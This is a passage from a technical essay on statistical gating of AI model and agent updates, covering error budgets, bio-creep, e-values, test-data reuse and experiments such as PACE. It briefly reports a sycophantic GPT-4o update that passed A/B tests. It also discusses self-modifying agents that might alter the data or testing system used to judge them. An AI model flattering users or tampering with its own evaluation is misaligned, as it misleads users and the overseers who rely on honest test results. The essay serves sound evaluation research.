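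Their numerical example is a firm with 1,000 business units whose ideas lower revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. The best threshold is between 0.29 and 0.57 standard errors, depending on the cost of data, compared with 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. When a test on all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the best strategy earns an average of 0.16% of revenue per idea. A conventional power calculation followed by a 5% test loses 0.535%, mostly because it tests 890 units instead of 110. If the firm changes only the threshold, it still loses 0.5%.

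In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) prove that some p-value threshold always reproduces the loss-based decision, so a company can keep its testing software and change only the threshold. At Netflix, the best thresholds were well above 5% if experiments cost nothing, but the advice was less clear when costs were included. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) similarly found the 5% rule "far from optimal" for Amazon's supply chain.

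A loss-based threshold can also be stricter than 5%. In the business-unit example, the result of a test on 13 or fewer units would have to exceed 1.645 standard errors, because so little data should not outweigh a poor track record. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, show that the best way to run tests depends on whether most of the total gain comes from typical ideas or from rare successes. If rare successes dominate, a firm should run many small tests and keep only the ideas with outstanding results. The 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, found that rare successes dominated in about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Successive checkpoints from one training run probably vary much less than ideas from different engineers, which favours fewer and larger tests.

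The main weakness of this approach is its reliance on past results. Bugs in a few old experiments can look like rare successes, as the draft notes, and a developer who changes the training reward may change how good a typical candidate is. The approach also assumes that the metric measures what matters. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests, and a looser threshold would only have made it easier to launch. An outside reviewer can check a fixed significance level without accepting the developer's prior beliefs, and a strict level gives some protection against repeated attempts with slightly altered candidates.

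A looser level is therefore easiest to justify for small, reversible changes to a well-understood metric and hardest to justify for guardrails, where the harm from one bad promotion can outweigh many small gains. In both cases, the developer can calculate the level from the likely losses before the test starts.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Sometimes the possible losses become clear only after the evidence comes in. A developer who planned to give the candidate to a few users may see strong evidence and want to give it to everyone, which would do more damage if the candidate were no better. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that p-values cannot safely guide such a choice. The paper's example is a vaccination campaign, but the same arithmetic applies to a model's rollout.

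Suppose the developer wants the expected loss to be at most ℓ if the null hypothesis is true. Three rollouts of increasing size would lose 20ℓ, 100ℓ and 500ℓ. It seems natural to require p-values of 5%, 1% and 0.2% for them, but the expected loss under the null is then

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20ℓ + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ

With an e-value E, the developer chooses the largest rollout whose loss is at most E × ℓ. Since E averages at most 1 under the null, the expected loss is at most ℓ, even if someone sets the possible losses after seeing the data. Grünwald also proves that if a rule has this guarantee and cannot be improved, it must use an e-value in this way.

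For this purpose, E must be the wealth at the time of the decision. The highest wealth so far cannot be used, because its expected value can exceed 1. Some bets also limit what the developer can decide later. If the gambler stakes everything on a final bet that leaves a wealth of either 0 or 20, the result can never justify a rollout that risks more than 20ℓ.

In *Choosing alpha post hoc*, Hemerik and Koning (2024) defend a single standard significance level. They consider a researcher who claims significance at 0.5% when the p-value is low enough and at 5% otherwise. If the null is true, the ratio of the actual error rate to the claimed level averages 1.9, when it should be at most 1. If the researcher can claim any level down to the p-value itself, the average is infinite. A shared convention prevents this, even if the number is arbitrary, because everyone knows the level before seeing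 the data.

E-values keep this average at or below 1, but Hemerik and Koning call them only a partial solution. The guarantee holds on average over all the levels a developer might claim, so it doesn't limit the error rate among tests that end in one particular claim. Koning's *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) adds that the guarantee depends on measuring excess error as a ratio, and that measuring it as a difference gives a different kind of evidence. Bayesian methods handle changing losses "for free", according to *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025), but they require a prior.

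In a later paper, Koning recommends reading an e-value of E as a rejection at level 1/E. A candidate that reaches its deadline with a wealth of 8 has therefore passed at the 12.5% level. That may be enough for a trial with a few users, but it doesn't meet a 5% standard set in advance.

### Why early winners look too good

The betting test overstates gains when it stops early, just as an ordinary significance test does. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 20, the win rate at promotion is about 0.525 + 14.9/n, where n is the number of pairs. A candidate promoted after 200 pairs must have won about 60% of them, whatever its true win rate. If that true rate is 55%, the developer will measure a gain of 1.2 points when the real gain is 0.6.

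Small samples cause the same problem without early stopping. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a report that rounding the corners of buttons and other web elements raised click-through rates by 55%. The original test had only 919 visits, so a lift much below 50% could not have been significant. In three new tests with about two to three million users each, the estimated lifts were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant at the 5% level.

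The simplest correction is to measure the gain again on traffic that arrives after the decision, since those data had no influence on it. Until then, the developer can *shrink* the estimate towards the average gain of past candidates. *Overcoming the winner's curse* gives the formula for normally distributed gains:

corrected gain = ω × measured gain + (1 − ω) × average past gain

The weight ω is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of candidates' true gains and e is the standard error of the new measurement. The table applies this formula to the running example, assuming that past candidates' gains had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

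| Discordant pairs at promotion | Win rate | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 2.1 points | 0.42 points |
| 200 | 60% | 1.2 points | 0.40 points |
| 600 | 55% | 0.6 points | 0.36 points |
| 880 | 54% | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |

The measured gain is four times as large after 100 pairs as after 880, but the corrected gains are nearly the same. A developer who added up the measured gains from a series of quick promotions would greatly overestimate the total improvement.

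The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution of past gains. A developer can estimate this distribution from earlier tests, as *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains. If candidates occasionally make very large gains, a formula that assumes a normal distribution shrinks those real gains too much. A distribution with fatter tails leaves extreme results closer to their measured values while still shrinking marginal ones heavily.

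## Controlling errors over a long sequence of updates

Suppose a developer tests every candidate at the 5% level and none of them is better than the incumbent. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false promotion, the chance of at least one false promotion passes 50% at the 14th test, or just under three days with one test every five hours. After 90 tests, or about 19 days, it is 99%.

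The share of promotions that are mistakes depends on what fraction of candidates are truly better than the current model. If one in ten is better, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, 1,000 candidates produce about 80 correct promotions and up to 45 false ones, so up to 36% of promotions are false. If only one in a hundred is better, the false share can reach 86%.

A false promotion in a superiority test usually installs a model about as good as the old one, so these figures are less serious than they sound. If the versions disagree on 6% of inputs, a candidate that wins only 45% of discordant pairs is 0.6 percentage points worse than the old model. With λ = 0.1, the cube of the gambler's wealth does not grow on average for this candidate. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the cube, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20³, or one in 8,000.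 If all 1,750 of a year's candidates were this bad, the developer would expect to promote at most about one every five years.

### How acceptable losses add up

Non-inferiority tests don't give this protection, because they are designed to pass models that are slightly worse. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and each update really loses 0.01 points. With enough data, almost every update will correctly pass. After a year of five-hour cycles, the model will have lost 17.5 points.

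This is bio-creep, which Feng and colleagues consider a greater risk for software than for drugs because a manufacturer can propose software changes easily and often, and can design each one after seeing how the last one performed.

Feng and colleagues studied policies that compare each candidate only with the latest approved model or only with the original, and proposed two that compare it with every model approved so far. Under their stricter definition, an approval is bad if the new model fails the acceptability rule against *any* earlier approved model. If no approval is bad, no endpoint can fall more than one margin below its previous best level.

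### Limiting bad approvals

Their first policy limits the expected *bad-approval count* within a moving window, such as the last 15 time steps. If the expected count is at most 0.2, the chance of any bad approval in the window is at most 20%.

The policy compares a candidate with the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. As with guardrails, each comparison can use the candidate's full significance level, because a bad candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison in which it is truly unacceptable.

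The level comes from a balance of unused error probability called *alpha-wealth*, which is different from the gambler's wealth. The balance starts at 20%. Testing a candidate uses part of it, and that part returns to the balance once the test has dropped out of the window. With one candidate per step and equal shares, each candidate gets about 1.3%.

A window of fifteen steps might last more than a year for a medical device that changes monthly, but it lasts only about three days on a five-hour cycle. The same 20% limit would then allow about 23 bad approvals a year. With an endless window, the policy uses up alpha-wealth and never regains any, so later candidates have less and less chance of approval, which statisticians call *alpha-death*.

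The second policy allows more bad approvals when the model is clearly improving. It names some approved models as *benchmarks*, each of which must be no worse than the previous benchmark on any endpoint and better on at least one. The *bad-approval ratio* is the number of bad approvals in the window divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. The *bad-benchmark ratio* has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of benchmarks named in error. For each ratio, the policy limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator. With a 20% limit and three new benchmarks in the window, the significance levels of the approval tests may add up to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

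Feng and colleagues divide by the number of benchmarks rather than the number of approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals. It could switch back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other, adding an approval each time without improving anything.

### How the approval policies performed

Feng and colleagues simulated the policies on a yes/no classification task. The endpoints were sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of five percentage points. The two simple policies used tests at the 5% level, and the two controlled policies used a 20% limit and a window of 15 steps. Each simulation ran 50 times.

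In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which endpoint got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the currently approved model, but any two in a row left both endpoints 1.25 points lower. The table gives the averages after 200 steps.

| Policy | Models approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
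|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with the latest | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Limit the bad-approval count | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Limit the two ratios | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Comparing only with the latest model led to a loss of about seven percentage points on both endpoints. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the final model would miss 285 instead of 212.

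Comparing only with the original did well here but badly in a second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. After the first 15 steps, the original was so much worse than the proposals that almost any of them could pass. This policy approved 43 models on average and ended at 74.9% sensitivity. The policy of comparing with the latest ended at 80.1%, and both controlled policies ended at 79.9%.

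The controlled policies were somewhat slower to adopt good models. When every proposal improved both endpoints by four points, average sensitivity over the 20 steps was 75.3% with the count policy, 75.7% with the ratio policy and 77.1% with comparison to the latest model. Approving everything without a test gave 79.0%. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, and the ratio policy yielded so few new benchmarks that it performed much like the count policy.

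These results depend on a window that excludes old errors and on a population that stays the same. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### A budget for the model's lifetime

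Wu and colleagues drop the window and limit the probability of *ever* making a false promotion, which statisticians call the *familywise error rate*. The developer chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives the kth test the level

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when added, and the first n levels add up to δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is less than δ for any number of tests.

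The guarantee then follows from the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that test k produces a false promotion, given everything that happened before it, is at most α_k. The chance of ever making a false promotion is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ. The tests need not be independent, and earlier results may influence which candidates the developer tries next. But the developer must set each level before seeing that test's data, and each test must be valid whatever happened earlier.

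The number of tests the developer has started, including those that failed or crashed, is k. A release script that resets k to 1 after a restart would silently create a second error budget.

Later tests need much more wealth but only moderately more data. The table continues the example of a candidate that wins 55% of discordant pairs, with λ = 0.1. Its last column assumes that the developer drops the candidate after one five-hour cycle, which supplies about 900 pairs.

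| Test | Wealth needed | Average pairs needed | Chance of promotion within 900 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test at a fixed 5% | 20 | 600 | 80% |
| 1st with the budget | 40 | 740 | 73% |
| 10th | 2,200 | 1,540 | 19% |
| 100th | 202,000 | 2,440 | under 1% |
| 1,750th (after a year) | 61 million | 3,580 | almost none |

If the developer knows the number of tests in advance, it is simpler to divide the error budget equally among them. If 5% is divided among 1,750 tests, each test must reach a wealth of 35,000, which takes about 2,090 pairs. Starting a new 5% budget each year would limit the risk to 5% per year but set no lifetime limit.

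When the budget holds and the developer uses the same score and population throughout, every promotion is a real improvement, so the model's average score never falls and bio-creep cannot affect it. Bio-creep can still affect guardrail metrics that have a non-inferiority margin, unless the developer also compares them with their values in earlier versions.

### What the stricter budget bought

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, requiring a proper test sometimes helped a lot, but replacing a fixed 5% level with a lifetime budget helped much less.

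Their first experiment tuned a program for numerical integration. The program's score was the share of 36 test problems it solved to a given accuracy, so the researchers knew exactly which changes were improvements. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes under each of three policies. The simplest policy adopted any change that did better on eight sampled problems. The other two used the same screen followed by a betting test, one at a fixed 5% level and the other at the levels set by the lifetime budget.

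| Policy | Sequences with a false promotion | Final score | Paired evaluations per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-problem screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screen and 5% test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screen and lifetime budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Here the lifetime budget gave no benefit over the 5% test and used 8% more evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the screen alone made no false promotions. All three policies reached the same final score, but the lifetime budget used more than three times as many evaluations as the screen.

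The second experiment simulated candidates that were better, equal or worse. The lifetime budget reduced the share of sequences with a false promotion from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. But at least 98.7% of the reduction came from sequences whose only errors were promotions of equal candidates. The fixed 5% test promoted a worse candidate in at most one of 2,000 sequences per setting.

The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gains were 0.25 on the simulation's scale, it accepted an average of 5.0 improvements per sequence, compared with 5.4 for the 5% test, and used 20% more data. When the largest gains were only 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.3 improvements, compared with 1.3 for the test, and the final gain was about three-quarters smaller.

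Part of that loss came from the bet, because the researchers fixed λ at 0.2. That is about twice the best value for a gain of 0.10, which in this simulation means that the candidate wins 55% of pairs, as in the running example. With at most 512 pairs, their test would detect such a candidate 28.7% of the time at a 5% level and 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level. The best possible test would detect it 73.3% and 14.6% of the time. A better bet would therefore help, but no test can reliably detect a gain this small at the tenth test's level with only 512 pairs.

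In both experiments, the 5% test made a false promotion in fewer than 5% of sequences, even though each sequence had 40 rounds. The rate stayed low because the screen removed many useless candidates and the betting test erred less often than its level allowed. A 5% test does not guarantee this in general, and a developer who tested thousands of candidates would have more than a 5% chance of making a false promotion.

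### When promotions must stop

Wu and colleagues also proved that a lifetime budget guarantees that promotions eventually end if, for some constant C, no possible result of a single test is more than C times as probable for the real candidate as for a useless one. The chance of promotion at test k is then at most C × α_k. Because the levels α_k add up to at most δ, the expected number of promotions over an infinite sequence is at most C × δ. This is finite, so there is a last promotion with probability 1.

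The second condition holds if every test uses at most a fixed number of independent win-or-loss results. With a limit of 512, C is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too large for the proof to give a useful estimate of when promotions will stop. For a developer with one cycle per candidate, the last column of the table above is a better guide.

The theorem doesn't apply if later tests can collect more data. Each time the number of tests doubles, a 55% candidate needs only about 280 more pairs. But if successive candidates improve by smaller amounts, each halving of the gain roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. So a developer who can let tests run longer is more likely to be stopped by shrinking gains than by the budget.

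### Limiting the share of false promotions

A developer who makes hundreds of useful updates may be willing to accept a few mistakes among them. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of promotions that are false (counted as zero if nothing is promoted). *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how to limit this rate when candidates enter and leave a running experiment at any time. Older methods required a decision on each candidate before the next test could start, but work such as *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) had already relaxed that restriction.

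In this design, some users always get the control version. Whenever a candidate joins or leaves, the system sets new assignment probabilities and starts a new series of random assignments. Each candidate has its own wealth, which changes only with results from users who got that candidate or the control while the candidate was active. Experimenters may use only past results to decide which candidates to add or remove.

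The cth candidate to enter gets the level

α × γ_c × (D + 1)

where D is the number of discoveries (candidates that have already passed) when it enters, and the fractions γ₁, γ₂, … are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The developer could use γ_c = 1/[c(c + 1)], as in the lifetime budget. If four of the first nine candidates have passed by the time the tenth enters, the tenth gets five times the level it would have had. It then needs a wealth of 440 instead of 2,200, or about 1,215 pairs instead of 1,540.

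To see why this works, suppose a useless candidate passes. Its wealth has reached 1/[α × γ_c × (D + 1)], and there are now at least D + 1 discoveries, including this one, so it makes up at most 1/(D + 1) of them. That fraction is no more than α × γ_c times its wealth. A useless candidate's wealth averages at most 1, so its expected contribution to the false share is at most α × γ_c. These contributions add up to at most α.

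Sandoval and colleagues tested the method on headline experiments that the media site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They simulated 18 months of continuous testing, with an average of 634 headline-and-image combinations a month and up to ten active at once. The method kept the false discovery rate below 5% and found about 1,900 real improvements, 12% more than the same method without the (D + 1) factor. That was within 30% of the number found by an idealised method that was given the true effects. Versions without a correction had false discovery rates about ten times as high.

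The underlying rule is conservative because it must remain valid however the tests depend on one another. *e-GAI* (2025) criticises it for wasting power and proposes a version of alpha-investing based on e-values, in which the significance level of each new test depends on the levels used in earlier tests and the discoveries made so far.

The false discovery rate is also only an average. A rate of 5% could mean that one promotion in 20 is false, or a 5% chance that all of them are. If no candidate is better than the control, any promotion makes the false share 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of ever making a false promotion. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) develops an alternative that bounds the actual number of false discoveries in every subset at once. A developer could look at the results, pick a group of promotions to keep, and still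 have a valid limit on how many in that group are false.

Each headline is tested against a control, and a bad choice doesn't affect the next article. A promoted checkpoint, however, replaces the incumbent that the other candidates were being tested against. Sandoval and colleagues say their framework can allow a different control in each period, but a developer would still have to restart those candidates' tests to learn whether they beat the new model.

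### Two frameworks for self-modifying agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies an error budget to agents that edit their own *harness*, the prompts, tools and code around a language model. Its system records every proposed change and the error probability allotted to it. For an unlimited number of edits, it uses the levels δ/[3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)], which shrink more slowly in the long run than Wu and colleagues' levels. In the running example, the 1,750th test would need about 3,100 pairs instead of 3,580. Replacing 3.39 with 2 would break the guarantee, because the levels would add up to 1.69δ.

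Sengupta tested the system on 52 software tasks. The controller for harness edits accepted none, and its run solved 36 tasks. A control run with the same configuration solved 29, so the gap of seven was due to chance. The full system, with that controller switched off, solved 34. Its five-task lead over the control is weak evidence of improvement because it is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same agent.

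The controller compares each edit only with the latest harness, so bio-creep is possible if the developer sets the tolerance for small losses above zero. Sengupta also leaves open whether the error guarantee holds when the agent's own changes alter the data used to judge it.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a minimum gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limit the average change, in either direction, on tasks where it used to succeed. After allowing for measurement error, the gain must outweigh the largest loss that the limit permits. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, the total improvement is, with 95% probability, at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step.

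This rule can block all further edits even with perfect measurement. If each task either succeeds or fails and the permitted average change is five points, no edit can pass once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of tasks, because the possible loss then exceeds any possible gain. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses.

Their experiment on data-science coding problems shows how often a cautious test can miss good candidates. The researchers ran 288 generated outputs repeatedly on separate tasks, and about 95 appeared to meet the improvement target. Only two had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks.

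### Which error to limit

Limiting the chance of error in each decision separately, as ZayxShawn's PACE does, suits frequent updates that the developer can easily undo, provided that the candidate must show a gain on a metric that captures what matters. Most false promotions will then be harmless, and a lifetime error budget would mainly prevent useless changes while also blocking useful ones. The case for the looser, per-decision limit weakens if switching versions is itself expensive, because switching to a candidate that is only as good as the current model is then a loss.

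A lifetime budget suits errors that a rollback cannot repair, such as deleted files or missed diagnoses. The developer can apply it to the guardrails that track these errors and keep a fixed level for the main metric. The budget requires more data, but the increase is manageable. In the earlier example with a one-point margin, a non-inferiority test at 5% needed about 3,600 paired inputs. Under the lifetime budget, the tenth test needs about 9,200 and the 1,750th about 21,500, which is less than a cycle and a half of traffic in the running example. Rare harms would still need far more data.

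Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires that the candidate cannot alter the testing system, which includes the scoring code, the test data and the record of how much of the allowed error probability has been used. A single mistaken change to any of these might invalidate every later test, so Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for such changes.

Limiting the false discovery rate makes most sense for many changes whose effects stay separate, such as prompts for different features, because a few bad changes then reduce the total benefit only slightly. It suits a chain of checkpoints less well, because later models can inherit a fault from a falsely promoted one. It also counts all mistakes equally. Twenty good updates to an agent's writing style would raise the significance level for the next candidate 21-fold, even if that candidate changed how the agent deletes files. A developer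 should therefore apply the method separately to changes with different risks.

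## When the same traffic trains, selects and tests the update

An error budget works only if each test in it is valid, which requires test data that had no part in shaping the candidate. A developer who learns from live traffic can easily break this condition by testing the candidate on the thousands of scored requests in the log that supplied the training rewards, instead of waiting for new ones.

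An anytime-valid test does not correct for using the same traffic to train, select and test an update. It lets the developer use the results so far to decide when to stop, but not to choose which candidate to test. The proof requires that a candidate no better than the current model be no more likely to win the next discordant pair than to lose it, whatever happened earlier. If the developer picked the candidate because it won on these same records, its wins will outnumber its losses on them even if it is no better.

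Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, all as good as the incumbent, and each disagrees with it on a different set of 100 logged inputs. A typical candidate wins about 50 of its pairs, but the luckiest of the 20 wins about 59. About 60% of the time, at least one candidate wins 59 or more, which is enough to pass a single-look test at the 5% level. On 100 new pairs, that candidate would win about 50. The betting test has the same weakness. With λ = 0.1, any one of these candidates has about a 4% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 within 900 pairs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is more than half.

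A developer choosing among 20 finished candidates can correct for the selection by requiring a wealth of 400 instead of 20. Once the records have guided the training, the developer has no simple count of candidates to correct for, because a large model can memorise individual requests. A candidate that had memorised the right answers in the log could win every discordant pair, and its wealth would pass 20 after 32 pairs.

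### Propose, freeze, then test

The safe order is to propose a candidate using any data, freeze it along with the scoring rule and the test, and count only requests that arrive afterwards. If the candidate fails and the developer adjusts it, the adjusted version is a new candidate. Its test starts with a wealth of 1, uses only requests that arrive after the new version is frozen, and runs at the next significance level in the error budget, which also counts failed attempts.

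Testing each candidate on traffic that arrives after its training data wastes no data. On a five-hour cycle, the first five hours of traffic can train candidate A. The next five hours test A and can then train candidate B, which the developer tests on the five hours after that. A record can test one candidate and later train another, but it may not test a candidate it helped train. This delays each update by at least one cycle, and some of the training data may be stale by then.

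Testing on requests that arrive after the training data does not fully separate the two if requests repeat. A programmer who gets a bad answer may send the same request again, and a candidate trained on the first attempt has an advantage on the second. That advantage may be real for this programmer, but it is weak evidence of how the candidate will perform for new users. The developer can avoid the problem by testing on a random group of users whose sessions never enter training.

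### What PACE found

The PACE experiments show what can happen when an agent ignores this order. They compared the usual rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score on the same 40 problems, with PACE, a paired betting test on those problems. ZayxShawn used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and left their weights unchanged. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the agent's system prompt, and PACE rejected the edit if its betting wealth had not reached 20 after all 40 problems.

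In the controlled setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was the one large improvement available. The main task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Under the usual rule, 30–42% of accepted edits brought no gain, and these include the 10–33% of accepted edits that lowered accuracy on fresh problems. PACE accepted no such edits in five runs on each of two model sizes. With the largest model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 percentage points under PACE and 54 under the usual rule, which did serious damage in some runs. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

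The second setting had no large improvement to find. ZayxShawn had the agent sample its answers at random, as deployed agents do, so its score varied even with the same prompt. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Edits accepted per run, usual rule | Share of those with no gain | Change in accuracy, usual rule | Edits accepted per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
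| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With so few runs, neither drop in accuracy is significant at the 5% level. The evidence is firmer that the usual rule constantly accepted pointless edits. At each of the two smaller sizes, PACE accepted one edit across three runs, and the published averages imply that neither edit helped. On SVAMP (more arithmetic problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions), the usual rule accepted 12–16 edits per run when no large gain existed, and PACE accepted none.

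These results are encouraging but limited. None of the five accepted edits was a mistake, but that is compatible with a true error share as high as 45%. The models are small and come from one family, and the agent changes only its prompt. The guarantee covers each candidate separately, not the whole run. It also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the 40 problems, but results on those problems determine which prompt the next edit starts from. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

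Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured that effect over longer runs. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Over 30 runs with a fixed set of 2,000 test records, promoting whichever candidate scored best led to 75 false promotions out of about 390. Using a paired test at the 5% level, modelled on PACE, led to four false promotions out of about 190. Testing each decision therefore removed most of the false promotions even though the test records were reused, but it carries no guarantee for the run as a whole. Sun and colleagues raise the same objection to Sengupta's certificates, which also assume that candidates are independent of the test data.

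### Reusing a test set safely

Fresh test records are sometimes too expensive, for example when doctors must label scans. A developer can then reuse a fixed test set by limiting what each test reveals about it.

Suppose the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. After nine tests there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories of passes and failures. Each history determines the tenth candidate, so the tenth test is one of 512 that could have been planned in advance. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among all these possible tests. If the developer saw exact scores, there would be far more possible histories, and the correction would be much larger.

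Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, applied this idea to medical software. They first simulated a developer who proposed 50 updates, all worse than the original, and kept changing the model in whatever direction had passed on the same 100 test records. Testing each update at the 10% significance level approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the developer would have reported an AUC gain of at least 0.02, although the actual AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

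Fifteen rounds allow 32,767 possible tests, so dividing a 10% error limit equally leaves only 0.0003% for each. Feng and colleagues recover some power by passing an approved update's share of the error on to later tests. They also relax the thresholds when successive models make similar predictions, because the test results are then correlated. In a simulation with mostly useful updates and 800 test records, equal division approved an average of two updates, while the new procedures approved 4.5 to 5.5. However, the new procedures don't let the developer see any scores, and the developer must fix the number of tests and the initial division of error in advance. The most powerful version also requires an exact plan for how the developer would update the model without any test feedback.

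Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, needs no fixed number of rounds. With one candidate per round, the level in round t after p promotions is

α/[t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × N]

where N is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier t − 1 rounds. Half of this level goes to the promotion test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. In the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 records, REUSE made no false promotions and improved accuracy by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for always promoting the best scorer. A simpler rule that divided 5% equally among 1,600 possible tests, and ignored the histories, made no false promotions either, but gained only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore shows that REUSE can find improvements, but not that its correction for histories was necessary.

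REUSE needs a larger test set as the history grows. If a candidate wins 55% of discordant pairs and disagrees with the incumbent on 6% of inputs, REUSE needs about 44,000 records to give it an even chance of promotion in round 10 after three promotions. A single-look test on fresh data under the lifetime budget needs 18,000. In round 100 after 20 promotions, the figures are about 211,000 and 33,000. But the same 211,000 records can be used in all 100 rounds, while fresh tests need new records each round.

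A developer who wants scores as well as decisions can use the *reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*). Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each model's average score on the training set with its average on a holdout set of records kept out of training. If the gap is below a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus noise. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these holdout scores. The noise hides the influence of any single record, which makes it hard to tune a model to the holdout set.

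Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each containing 10,000 random variables and a random label. An analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them. Accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although no method could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but with weaker settings than its proof requires. To answer 100 questions within four percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten large gaps between training and holdout results, the proof's formula requires about 86 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a variant that gives only yes-or-no answers, which allows a much wider class of hypotheses.

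Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem, because entrants can submit many times and see their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which an entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. If 4,000 hidden labels determine the score, 1,000 random submissions produce a combined entry that scores about 61% on those labels and 50% on any others. The paper's algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Its worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, instead of with the square root of that number. On 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, but those entrants had barely overfitted.

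Under the Ladder, entrants learn nothing about small improvements. Halving the guaranteed error also takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. Keeping the best score accurate to within two points over 100 submissions would take roughly five million records. The method makes the leaderboard accurate but does not limit the risk of a false promotion. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, using a test at roughly the 15% level that they call "primarily heuristic".

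For a developer who gets 15,000 new paired inputs every five hours, fresh data are usually a better choice than reused data. Reuse makes more sense for small sets of expensive expert judgements. With those sets, pass-or-fail methods need much less data than methods that return scores.

### When an AI system makes the launch decision

The rule for deciding launches may keep changing. For example, a company can have an AI agent analyse each experiment and decide whether to launch the new version, while developers edit the agent's prompt, add tools or swap the underlying model. The agent may also revise its own procedure.

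Such changes can push the error rate far above its target. In one hypothesis-testing agent with a 10% target, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the estimated rate of false rejections from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark. Even an agent that uses only valid tests can produce too many false rejections if it chooses among them after seeing the data.

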